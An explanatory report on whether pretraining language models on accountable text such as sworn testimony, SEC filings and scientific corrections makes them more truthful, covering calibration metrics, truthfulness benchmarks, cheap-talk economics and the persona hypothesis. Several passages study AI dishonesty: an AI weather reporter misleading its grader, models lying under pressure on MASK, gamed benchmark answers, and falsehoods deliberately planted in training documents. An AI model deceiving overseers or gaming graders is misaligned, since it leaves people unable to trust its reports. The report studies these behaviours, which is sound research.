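# Does pretraining on statements made under accountability make language models more truthful?

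## What counts as an accountable statement, and what truthfulness means for a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, mostly using text from the open web. Few of the people who wrote that text had anything to lose if it was wrong. A smaller body of writing comes from people who did, such as witnesses under oath, executives who certify their company's accounts, and scientists who correct their published results. Some researchers argue that this accountable text is a better foundation for training. If they are right, a model must be able to learn something from it that it can't learn from ordinary text on the same subject.

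Facebook has published the size of its audience in both kinds of text. In *Two Billion People Coming Together on Facebook*, a post that also promoted a personalized video, Nowak and Spiller (2017) announced "2 billion people connecting and building communities on Facebook every month". US companies with publicly traded shares also file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the chief executive and chief financial officer must sign certifications of it. In its *Form 10-K* for 2019, Facebook counted 2.50 billion "monthly active users", not people. It also estimated that duplicate accounts made up about 11% of these users, in a passage that appears in BloombergQuint's *Facebook may have 275 mn duplicate accounts globally*.

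The two numbers are two and a half years apart, so part of the gap is growth. The quarter to September 2017, covered by Facebook's *Form 10-Q* (2017), is a closer match. For that quarter, according to Business Insider's *Facebook quietly updated two key numbers about its user base*, Facebook reported 2.07 billion monthly users and estimated that 10% were duplicates and 2–3% fake. Subtracting those leaves about 1.8 billion people. Facebook had only just raised the estimates, from 6% and 1%, but even by the old ones, 2 billion accounts would have meant about 1.86 billion people. So the post was not a wild exaggeration, but it left out the estimates of duplicate and fake accounts that the company was giving its investors. The company, now called Meta, still does this. On its earnings call in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of more than 3.5 billion people using its apps every day. Meta's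 filings describe such counts as estimates based on account activity.

A model trained on both versions could learn only the more exact fact. It could learn that documents headed "Form 10-K" contain caveats and cheerful blog posts don't, and continue to leave caveats out of the blog posts it writes. Or it could learn the habit of giving the basis for a number and apply it to other subjects, such as medicine or history. Only this last outcome would make the model more truthful in general.

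### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each token given the ones before it. The quantity they push down is the average surprise:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. The formula has no term for truth or for the penalty an author faced. A false sentence counts as much as a true one of the same length, and a popular myth repeated in the same words on thousands of pages is easy to predict. A model can learn about the penalty only through its traces in the text, such as a heading, an oath or cautious wording.

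Developers control the data mixture, meaning the shares of different kinds of text. If each kind k has an average loss L(k) and makes up a share w(k) of the training tokens, training minimizes the sum of w(k) × L(k), so text with a larger share has more influence on what the model learns. Company filings start with a small share. Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business collected millions of them into *BeanCounter* (2024), a dataset of 159 billion tokens. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining data, has just under 15 trillion tokens after developers remove duplicates, according to Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*. If developers added the filings to it once, they would make up roughly 1% of the total. Nearly all of that text would be new, since less than 0.1% of *BeanCounter* appears in existing datasets built from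 Common Crawl.

Developers can raise the share of filings by repeating them or by removing some of the web pages. They can also take a finished model and continue pretraining it on the chosen text alone, as Wang and Levy did with two small models. After pretraining, further stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. These stages can change how a model expresses what it learned in pretraining, so a comparison of two data mixtures is of little use unless both models get the same later training.

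### Claim, author, penalty

This report calls a statement accountable if it makes a claim that others can check, its author can be identified, and the author faces a legal, financial or professional penalty if the claim turns out to be false. The penalty depends on the first two conditions, because nobody can penalize an author who can't be traced or whose claim is too vague to be wrong. The opposite of an accountable statement is cheap talk, which takes the speaker no effort or money to produce and carries no penalty if it is false.

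Sworn testimony is the oldest example of an accountable statement. A witness in a US federal court who willfully states something material that they do not believe commits perjury and risks up to five years in prison. But the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer can be badly misleading without being perjury.

Liability is broader for company filings. An executive who certifies a periodic report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is willful. Investors can also sue over false statements and over omissions of material facts that make a company's other statements misleading. Wang and Levy argue that filings are more likely to be truthful than web text because companies "face civil and criminal penalties"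 if they are not.

The penalty for a false correction to the scientific record is mostly professional. The researchers who wrote a paper, or the journal's editors, publish a signed notice that a stated result is wrong. If the notice itself proved false, they would lose standing with the colleagues who judge their next paper and grant application. Prison is rarely a risk. The sanctions for fabricating data are harsher, and the US government can bar a researcher from federal funding for years.

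Besides carrying a penalty, all three kinds of text have usually been checked by someone. Opposing counsel cross-examines the witness, auditors go through the annual accounts, and a correction exists only because someone found the error. If a model did learn more from such text, the checking might be the reason, and a fair experiment would have to separate its effect from that of the penalty.

Accountability varies even within one company. In April 2020 the video-call company Zoom wrote on its blog that it had 300 million daily users. It then corrected this to 300 million daily "participants", which counts a person once for each meeting they join, and its shares fell about 7%, as reported in Bloomberg News' *Zoom clarifies it has 300 million ‘participants,’ not users* (2020). Zoom's *Shareholder Letter* (2021) uses the corrected wording. A blog post can therefore have consequences. In its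 *Form 10-K* (2021), Zoom states that its blog is not part of the annual report but warns investors that information posted there could be material. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on the Use of Company Web Sites* (2008) updated guidance from 2000 that already covered companies' liability for what they put online. The term "cheap talk" fits a corporate blog only loosely and an anonymous forum much better.

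Some other kinds of text are harder to place.

- **An anonymous review.** "The kitchen had mice" is a checkable claim, but readers cannot tell who made it. A restaurant can sometimes get a court to unmask the reviewer. That is rare enough that most reviewers can ignore it, so the review counts as cheap talk.
- **A forecast.** The author has a name and time will check the claim, but being wrong is usually no offense. US securities law shields companies from private suits over forecasts that they label as such and surround with meaningful warnings. Hence Zoom's advice to its own investors: "You should not rely on forward-looking statements as predictions of future events."
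- **A politician's speech.** Everyone knows who gave it, and parts of it are checkable. But nobody can sue a member of Congress over a speech on the House floor, and voters punish falsehood unreliably. A British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign, which is a real professional penalty, so the answer depends on the chamber and the speaker.
- **A signed newspaper correction.** This one qualifies. It makes a narrow claim over a name, and a second error in the same place would embarrass the paper and might help a plaintiff in a libel suit.

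Certified filings contain forecasts and advertising alongside audited revenue, which makes it harder to assemble a dataset of accountable statements. In the same annual report, Zoom describes its product as a platform that "delivers happiness", which no auditor can test. Sorting text by document type will therefore label many sentences as accountable even though no penalty attaches to them.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

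People use "truthful" and "honest" almost interchangeably, but for language models the difference matters a good deal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a speaker truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match its own beliefs. In their formal version, an answer y to a question about some variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if the speaker considers no other value more probable:

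Pr(Y = y | what the speaker observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the speaker observes), for every possible y′

The probabilities here come from the speaker's own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

Their running example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions from instrument readings. Suppose its wind gauge has jammed at zero on a windy day. If the reporter doesn't know this, its answer of "no wind" is honest but false. If it knows about the jam and infers from the other instruments that a wind is blowing, but still answers "no wind" because the person grading it will look at the same gauge, the answer is dishonest. It would be just as dishonest if the inference were wrong and the air were still, even though the answer would then be true.

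Calibration is how closely a reporter's stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. If the reporter gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the reporter is well calibrated at that level. The definition of honesty doesn't cover confidence, so a reporter who is 51% sure of rain can honestly answer "rain", just as one who is 99% sure can.

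Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are also true. Their main result is that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee an honest agent, because an agent that has learned to predict its grader's verdict earns the same reward as an honest one as long as the grader makes no mistakes. The theorem concerns training by feedback, not pretraining on documents, but people who write under threat of penalty are in a comparable position, because the penalty depends on what a court or regulator can establish.

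The law penalizes dishonesty in some cases and inaccuracy in others. A witness who is sincerely mistaken does not commit perjury, but a company that sells new shares using a registration statement with a material error is liable to the buyers even if it believed the statement was true. "Text written under penalty" therefore covers some authors who had reason to be sincere and others who had reason to be accurate.

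### Putting numbers on confidence

Researchers commonly use two measures of calibration. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. In its usual form for right-or-wrong answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A forecaster cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster gives p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

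Expected calibration error compares groups of answers. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of group b − average confidence of group b|

Take a model, A, that answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers and gets four right. It is 60% confident in the other five and gets two right. The confident group adds 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 to the Brier sum and the less confident group adds 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40, so the score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, each with half the weight, so the calibration error is 0.15. Models B and C also get six of the ten right:

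| Model | Confidence and results | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers (4 right), 60% on five (2 right) | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| B | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0.240 | 0 |
| C | 80% on five answers (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0.200 | 0 |

B has a perfect calibration error and the worst Brier score. It knows how often it is right overall but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, and A, overconfident as it is, can. A paper that reports calibration error alone may therefore be praising a model for being uniformly vague. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since a perfectly calibrated model would often miss these shares by luck.)

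Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage or by computing one from the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. The two measures often disagree, and later training can change one without changing the other.

### What the main tests measure

For several years the standard test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions were written to elicit popular misconceptions, such as those about the effects of knuckle-cracking. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. This finding did much to spread the worry that pretraining on web text teaches models to repeat human error.

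In 2026, TruthfulQA is useful mainly for understanding older papers. Its questions and answers have been online for years, so newer models have probably trained on them. A model that declined every question would get full marks for truthfulness, so the designers had to score informativeness separately. The multiple-choice version had a worse flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, showed that simple rules could pick the right option almost 80% of the time with the question hidden. The designers have since released a two-option version to prevent such shortcuts.

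Short factual questions that allow the model to abstain have largely taken its place. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 questions with one brief, indisputable answer each, and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Google DeepMind published a cleaned-up set of 1,000 the following year. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. On 100 questions, a model with 50 right and 50 wrong answers scores 0, while one with 45 right, 5 wrong and 50 abstentions scores 40 despite its lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis made the test part of its general Intelligence Index in January 2026, so it now affects how new models rank.

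None of these tests distinguishes lies from mistakes. MASK, a benchmark released in 2025 by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is meant to. The researchers first ask a model a factual question in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model under pressure, for example by casting it as a publicist for a company with something to hide, and compare its answer with that belief. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while a false answer that matches it counts as a mistake. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Training on accountable text could have the same result. A model trained on more company filings might score higher on factual questions only because it has learned more about companies, and be no less likely to lie about them.

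## The case that penalties for falsehood make better training text

Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy, who collected the company filings in *BeanCounter*, make the clearest case for training on accountable text. Most of what a language model knows about business comes from web pages. Chicago Booth compares this to hiring a financial adviser who trained on Reddit posts and tabloid headlines. Wang and Levy trust filings more, partly because companies face penalties for false statements and executives certify the filings. Companies also rely on filings to communicate with investors, so they have a reason to write them carefully.

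Wang and Levy don't set their argument out in steps, but a general case for accountable text needs four premises:

1. Penalties deter people from making false statements.
2. Text written under a penalty therefore contains fewer falsehoods than ordinary text.
3. A model reproduces what its training text says, so fewer falsehoods go in and fewer come out.
4. The improvement reaches topics that the accountable text does not cover.

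The first three premises are enough for someone who only wants a better model for finance. The claim that accountable text makes models more truthful in general also depends on the fourth premise, which is the most doubtful.

### What the filings contain

The SEC publishes the filings it receives in an online database called EDGAR. To build *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy downloaded everything from January 1996 to the end of 2023, about 3 terabytes compressed. Most earlier datasets used only annual or quarterly reports, but *BeanCounter* also includes announcements of unscheduled events (Form 8-K), registration documents of investment funds, and the attachments to all of these. After Wang and Levy dropped standardized forms and very short documents, 159 billion tokens remained, or 111 billion without near-duplicates. In the published version, they matched the text to about 16,600 companies,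 and banks and other financial firms supplied the most text.

The certification covers less of this text than Wang and Levy suggest. Section 1350 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires executives to certify that each periodic report containing financial statements "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. Annual and quarterly reports, with their attachments, supply 22.6 billion tokens, about 14% of the dataset. A few smaller categories, such as foreign companies' annual reports, also need certification. Congress passed the law in July 2002, so the first six and a half years of filings predate it. Companies can still be liable for falsehoods in uncertified filings, so the argument from penalties applies to those too.

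Some of the text consists of promises and definitions, which can't be false. Attachments supply 29% of the tokens, and some are contracts made up largely of such text. American Airlines, for example, attached a credit agreement to its 2016 annual report that is about as long as the report's main document. Wang and Levy's software also removes numeric tables, including most of the balance sheets and income statements, which auditors check most closely. It keeps the notes to the accounts, which are mostly prose.

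Wang and Levy put text from known frauds in a separate split. They identified the companies from the enforcement actions that the SEC generally publishes when it catches a company committing fraud. The split has 308 million tokens, equal to about 0.2% of the main dataset. Text from undetected frauds remains in the main dataset, and Wang and Levy warn that even lawful filings can mislead.

The fraud split could help test their argument. Its documents have the same format as honest filings, and their authors faced the same threat of punishment. A developer could continue pretraining one copy of a model on the fraud split and another on filings by similar companies from the same years. If the two copies were equally truthful, any gain from training on filings would probably come from their subject or style, not their accuracy. The test would have to be sensitive, because most sentences in a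 fraudulent company's filings are probably true.

### Choosing text for its accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed changing what models learn to imitate. Developers could give more weight to "textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists" and less to unreliable content. They could also add text rated for truthfulness, or attach evidence such as maps, sensor readings and database entries, so that a model can connect a statement with the facts that make it true.

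This proposal selects text for accuracy, regardless of why its author was careful. A textbook writer who gets a date wrong may get a bad review and perhaps have to correct it in a second edition, which is hardly a penalty in Wang and Levy's sense. But somebody has to decide what is accurate across trillions of tokens. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture any institution that judges the truth of what AI systems say, and a developer's filter for true text would be open to the same pressure.

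Selecting by penalty avoids much of this difficulty. A developer only has to recognize the type of document, and can leave judging its accuracy to the courts, regulators and rival experts who would have pursued the author over a falsehood. That may be the best practical argument for accountable text. The argument has become more relevant since 2021, when Evans and colleagues predicted that AI systems would eventually write most of the text on the web and make the web harder to filter for accuracy. A chief executive who certifies an annual report is liable for it even if a chatbot wrote the first draft.

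### Why a penalty deters some lies

Evans and colleagues argue that humans lie much less than they could. They credit laws against perjury, fraud and defamation, along with social disapproval and the difficulty of paying other people to lie for you without one of them revealing it. Economists have tried to work out how much of this restraint depends on what a liar stands to lose.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of communication when there is no penalty for anything the sender says. The sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on what the sender says. When the two want different things, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

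Suppose a company's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Investors want an accurate estimate, while the manager wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. The manager can credibly tell them only whether the value is above or below 0.3. If the message is "low", investors estimate 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and if it is "high", they estimate 0.65. A manager whose company is worth exactly 0.3 wants them to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. The manager prefers "low" if the company is worth less than that and "high" if it is worth more. Investors couldn't trust a report with three or more grades, because managers near the boundaries would claim the better grade. If the manager wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, even a two-grade report isn't credible, and investors learn nothing.

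But cheap talk is informative when both sides want the same thing. Someone who answers a stranger's question about bicycle repair usually has no reason to mislead them. Much of the web is like this, and the falsehoods there are mostly sincere mistakes. People who write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis generally believe it. A penalty can reduce such mistakes only by making authors check their facts. The economic models are about lying, so they cover only part of the first premise.

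Now put a price on lying. In the simplest version, a speaker who cares only about the payoff lies when

gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an executive would gain $1 million from a higher share price and would find the full penalty for lying, including prison, as bad as losing $20 million. If the executive invents $50 million of revenue, auditors can ask for invoices and bank records. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is more than the gain. The claim that "our customers have never been happier" is much harder to check. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only $200,000, so the executive makes the claim whether or not it is true. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter the executive from making it falsely.

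So the second premise holds better for some sentences than for others, even within one document. People are also less calculating than the rule implies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites experiments in which people seem averse to lying even when they face no penalty for it.

Real speakers can also choose how far to stretch the truth. In Kartik's model, a lie hurts the sender more the further it is from the truth, and a number k sets how steeply this harm rises. The harm can come from random audits or from the work of falsifying accounts. At k = 0 the model reduces to cheap talk, and as k becomes very large, senders come close to telling the truth. In between, almost everyone exaggerates. Receivers know this and discount every claim, so a sender who told the plain truth would seem worse than they are. The scale has a top, so the very best types can't exaggerate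 any further, and receivers can't tell them apart.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, use a related model in which the scale has no top. In its simplest case, the sender knows the exact truth, gains one unit for each unit by which the receiver's estimate rises, and pays

cost of lying = (c / 2) × (exaggeration)²

An extra unit of exaggeration then adds c × exaggeration to the penalty and gains the sender 1, so the sender exaggerates by 1/c. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration, but no finite penalty removes it. Investors who understand the situation subtract 1/c and recover the truth. A language model that only learns to predict the report reproduces the inflated figure. To correct for it, the model would have to learn the size of the bias from other documents, such as later accounts of what happened.

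Heavier penalties can also make a report less informative. Bertomeu and Cheynel distinguish a penalty for departing from the literal truth from a penalty for leaving the reader with a false belief. The two differ because words and reporting rules describe the world imperfectly. US accounting rules, for instance, generally have a company report land at the price it paid. If it bought a site in 1970 for $1 million and the site is now worth $80 million, the figure in its accounts is correct under the rules but gives investors almost no information about the land's current value. In their model, a higher penalty for literal untruth reduces exaggeration but makes senders stick to such figures even when they have better information. A higher penalty for deception makes the report more informative but increases exaggeration, which readers can predict and subtract.

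Senders can also avoid lying by being vague or saying nothing, and an extension of Kartik's model lets them do so without penalty. He also notes that a company can accompany an earnings report, where misstatements are penalized, with explanations that carry no such penalty, much as Zoom published advertising alongside its audited figures.

### How far a few true statements go

Good evidence supports the third premise. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans found that larger models tended to repeat misconceptions more often. These misconceptions are examples of what they called "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that a model's training data makes likely. More recent experiments have planted falsehoods deliberately. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents, and the models then gave the planted answer to a direct question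 95.8–100% of the time.

When training text contains two conflicting versions of a fact, models tend to give them nearly equal probability. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found this in four models fine-tuned on conflicting facts, with probabilities such as 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL. A fact with no conflicting version got 0.60–0.66.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether models have any preference for the truth beyond this. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

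When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the models preferred the correct ones 43.5–48.8% of the time, and closer to 50% once Krestnikov allowed for differences in length. When the errors were random, the largest model in this series preferred the correct solutions 59% of the time. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, at about 50% against consistent errors and 54–57% against random ones. There was one exception, an unusual false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, where the models did favour the correct solutions. These models are tiny by current standards, and most of the tests are in mathematics. Still, the results suggest that random errors partly cancel out, while a falsehood that everyone repeats in the same form does not. Accountable text would then be most valuable where it contradicts a popular and consistent falsehood.

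Even there, it has to compete with everything else in the training data. Suppose a falsehood makes up 40% of the ordinary mentions of some question and 10% of the accountable ones. If a is the accountable share of all mentions, a model that matches frequencies gives the false answer at a rate of

error = (1 − a) × 40% + a × 10%

If 10% of the text is accountable, this is 36% + 1% = 37%. The accountable text is a quarter as likely as the rest to contain the falsehood, but the model's error falls by only three percentage points.

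| Accountable share of mentions | Model's error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 1% | 39.7% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% |

Accountable text would have to supply two-thirds of the mentions to halve the error. According to Chicago Booth, Levy suggests that developers of very large models use the filings in a late stage of pretraining called annealing, when developers such as Meta concentrate on high-quality documents. That would give the filings more influence than their share of all tokens implies.

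The share in the formula is a share of the mentions of one particular question. A little-known company's own filings may be most of what a model ever reads about its revenue, so adding them could remove nearly all of the error. Filings rarely mention knuckle-cracking, so their accountable share for that question stays close to zero however many the developer adds.

Small changes can matter more if the model always gives its most probable answer. If a falsehood makes up 52% of ordinary mentions and 10% of accountable ones, a mix with 10% accountable mentions lowers its share to 47.8%, and the model's answer switches from false to true. In the 40% example, the most probable answer was already true, so the extra text would not change it. Krestnikov found something similar with consistent errors. When the false version outnumbered the true one by 60 to 40, the model preferred it in 72% of pairs,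 and when the ratio was 80 to 20, it did so in 90%.

The arithmetic also assumes that a model treats all mentions alike. A supporter of accountable text could reply that a good model learns to tell a filing from a forum post. If the developer could then get the model to answer every question as if it were writing a filing, its error would be 10% even if filings made up only 1% of the mentions. That would make dilution much less serious, but the model would have to learn which sources are reliable as well as what they contain.

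Models learn wording as well as numbers. Tian and Rizoiu used a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Models trained on the false posts said that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number of arrests. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training text gave the uninflated count of 24. A penalty for literal falsehood would deter the inflated number more reliably than it would deter the misleading wording.

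### Topics the text does not cover

The dilution formula doesn't help a model answer questions on subjects outside the filings. The fourth premise holds only if the model learns a general habit, such as giving the basis for a number or claiming no more than the evidence supports, and applies it to unfamiliar subjects.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues expected a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to lose its truthfulness if the subject changed from politics to neuroscience, or the setting from scholarly questions to a Twitter fight. They attributed this to the models' limited sophistication, and argued that more capable models would better understand evidence, proof and where a claim comes from, and would carry truthfulness over to new subjects and settings more effectively. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so there is now less reason for that doubt. A model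 that understands why an auditor asks for invoices might well apply the same standard to a medical claim.

Tian and Rizoiu's results are less encouraging. Besides asking their models direct questions, they had them play a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed procedure turns factual answers into a choice of cards. Training on false documents changed nearly all of the direct answers, but it raised the share of game choices that followed the falsehood by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points compared with matched training on true documents. Later training on corrections restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. The effect on game choices was this small even though they depended on the fact that the documents had changed. The effect of training on company filings would have to carry over further, improving a model's answers about medicine and history, where filings supply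 few of the facts.

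## The case that a model learns who is speaking rather than to be honest

One account of next-token prediction casts doubt on whether a model would learn a general habit of truthfulness from text written under accountability. Training text comes from millions of writers who disagree with one another, so to predict it well, a model has to infer what kind of writer produced a passage and continue as that writer would. On this account, a model trained on company filings learns how people write in company filings. This adds one more kind of writer it can imitate, but whether it answers a question truthfully still depends on which kind the prompt leads it to imitate.

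Take again a falsehood that makes up 40% of the ordinary mentions of some question and 10% of the accountable ones. If accountable text supplies a tenth of the mentions, a model that ignores who is speaking gives the false answer 37% of the time. Now let the model treat the prompt's wording as evidence about the speaker. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the speaker is accountable = (accountable mentions ÷ ordinary mentions) × (frequency of the wording in accountable text ÷ its frequency in ordinary text)

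Suppose a prompt reads like a filing, with wording 81 times as common in accountable text as in ordinary text. The odds that the text is accountable are then 1/9 × 81 = 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and the model's error rate is 90% × 10% + 10% × 40% = 13%. If the same question is worded like a forum post, in a style 11 times as common in ordinary text, the odds fall to 1 to 99 and the error rate rises to 39.7%.

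| Wording of the prompt | Error if 10% of mentions are accountable | Error if 20% are |
|---|---|---|
| Like a filing | 13% | 11.4% |
| No clue to the speaker | 37% | 34% |
| Like a forum post | 39.7% | 39.3% |

Doubling the accountable share does almost nothing for someone who asks the question casually. Rewording the question helps a great deal.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested an account of this kind. They wanted to explain how a model could tell truth from falsehood at all, since nobody labels its training text as true or false. They start from the writers, whom they call agents. Each agent, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, has its own beliefs and style. Agents that resemble one another form a cluster, and a persona is what the members of a cluster have in common. In symbols,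 a persona λ makes some agents θ more likely, and an agent makes some texts x more likely:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

The model has only the text to work from. To predict the next words, it infers the persona, meaning the cluster of similar writers the text seems to come from, represents it in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and produces what members of that cluster would write. No writer is right about everything, so a general notion of truthfulness has to come from the cluster. The model can link a reliable source on vaccines with a reliable source on earthquakes only if truthful writers share recognizable features.

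If this is right, it should be possible to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be truthful before it has written a word. Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and had an automatic judge mark each answer as truthful or not. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the mark from the model's activations on the question alone. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% would mean it found every case with no false alarms. The score rose as the probe covered more of the question. On the fixed instruction that preceded every question, the probe did no better than chance.

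About 61% of Alpaca's answers were untruthful, so always predicting "untruthful" would have been right about 61% of the time. Joshi and colleagues' probe did modestly better, with a best accuracy of about 70%. They suggest that the probe detects the style of a question or a false assumption built into it. It may also detect how tempting the misconception is, which depends more on the question than on any persona. The topic alone doesn't explain the result, because the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories.

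### Training on true answers and on false ones

In their other main experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained one copy of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and a second copy on false answers, then tested both on the remaining 164 questions. The facts in the training questions were of little use on the test, since learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. As controls, they trained further copies on the same number of questions from two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested every copy on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

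| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training on true answers nearly doubled the model's truthfulness on unrelated questions. The gain also appeared when the training set left out a whole category, such as the specialized subjects (law, health and economics). A fifth of the data worked as well as four-fifths. So few examples can't have taught the model much about the world, which suggests that they mainly changed which of its existing answers it gave.

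A footnote in the paper notes that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could score higher just by learning to contradict the question. The BIG-bench questions were included to rule out such tricks, but training on true answers raised truthfulness on them only from 54% to 59%. The margin of error is nearly 11 points either way, so that gain could easily be chance. The fall to 31% after training on false answers is too large for that. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions than that truthfulness does.

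For accountable text, the controls may matter most. The answers in TriviaQA are true as well, yet training on them did not make Alpaca more truthful. Joshi and colleagues had expected this, because few people online hold a popular false belief about such questions, and a right answer therefore gives little sign of what kind of source it came from. (Trivia may also have taught the model to answer too curtly, since its score went down.)

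Like trivia, most facts in a company filing don't contradict any popular myth. A correct revenue figure for a regional bank therefore reveals little about whether its author would repeat a myth about vaccines. A retraction of a widely repeated medical finding reveals much more, as does expert testimony that rebuts a common belief under oath. If the persona hypothesis is right, training on a small collection of such text might improve a model's general truthfulness more than training on billions of tokens of company filings.

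### Truth-tellers who have nothing in common

Tuning a finished model can't show where a truthful persona comes from, so Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic data. In this data, simulated agents write equations with made-up operators, each of which has a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, 3 op 2 equals 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each equation begins with a label for the agent who wrote it. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

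There are seven agents, A to G, and four operators. A, B and C use all four operators in the training data. D, E, F and G never use the fourth, so the model has to predict how they would use it. On the first three operators, G is truthful, D is untruthful, and E and F are mixed.

In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing. The model completed G's equations with the fourth operator truthfully and D's untruthfully. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model showed no clear pattern, and it completed even G's equations untruthfully, because the agent whose record most resembled G's was wrong about the fourth operator. Both versions contained plenty of true equations with that operator, and they differed only in whether the agents who were truthful about it were also truthful about the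 same other operators.

The models still encoded the answers they didn't give. Just before the result of an equation, probes recovered the true answer from the activations with 92–100% accuracy and the false answer with 79–96%, whichever agent was "speaking". Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. So the models seem to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the agent, which would explain why a little tuning can have such a large effect.

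This also limits how much accountable text could help, because a truthful persona can lead a model only to true answers it has learned. Joshi and colleagues note that, under their hypothesis, truthfulness would not generalize to contexts where the training data contains no true statements. At best, filings could help a model choose medical facts over myths when it has learned both from other text.

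The miniature world is much tidier than the web, where documents often don't identify their authors, truthful people disagree, and a myth may be easier to learn than the truth. The experiments also don't establish which features distinguish the truthful persona in a real model, or whether those features are related to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses small models to test a related explanation, which relies on true statements tending to occur near other true statements.

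### A truthful voice or a corporate one

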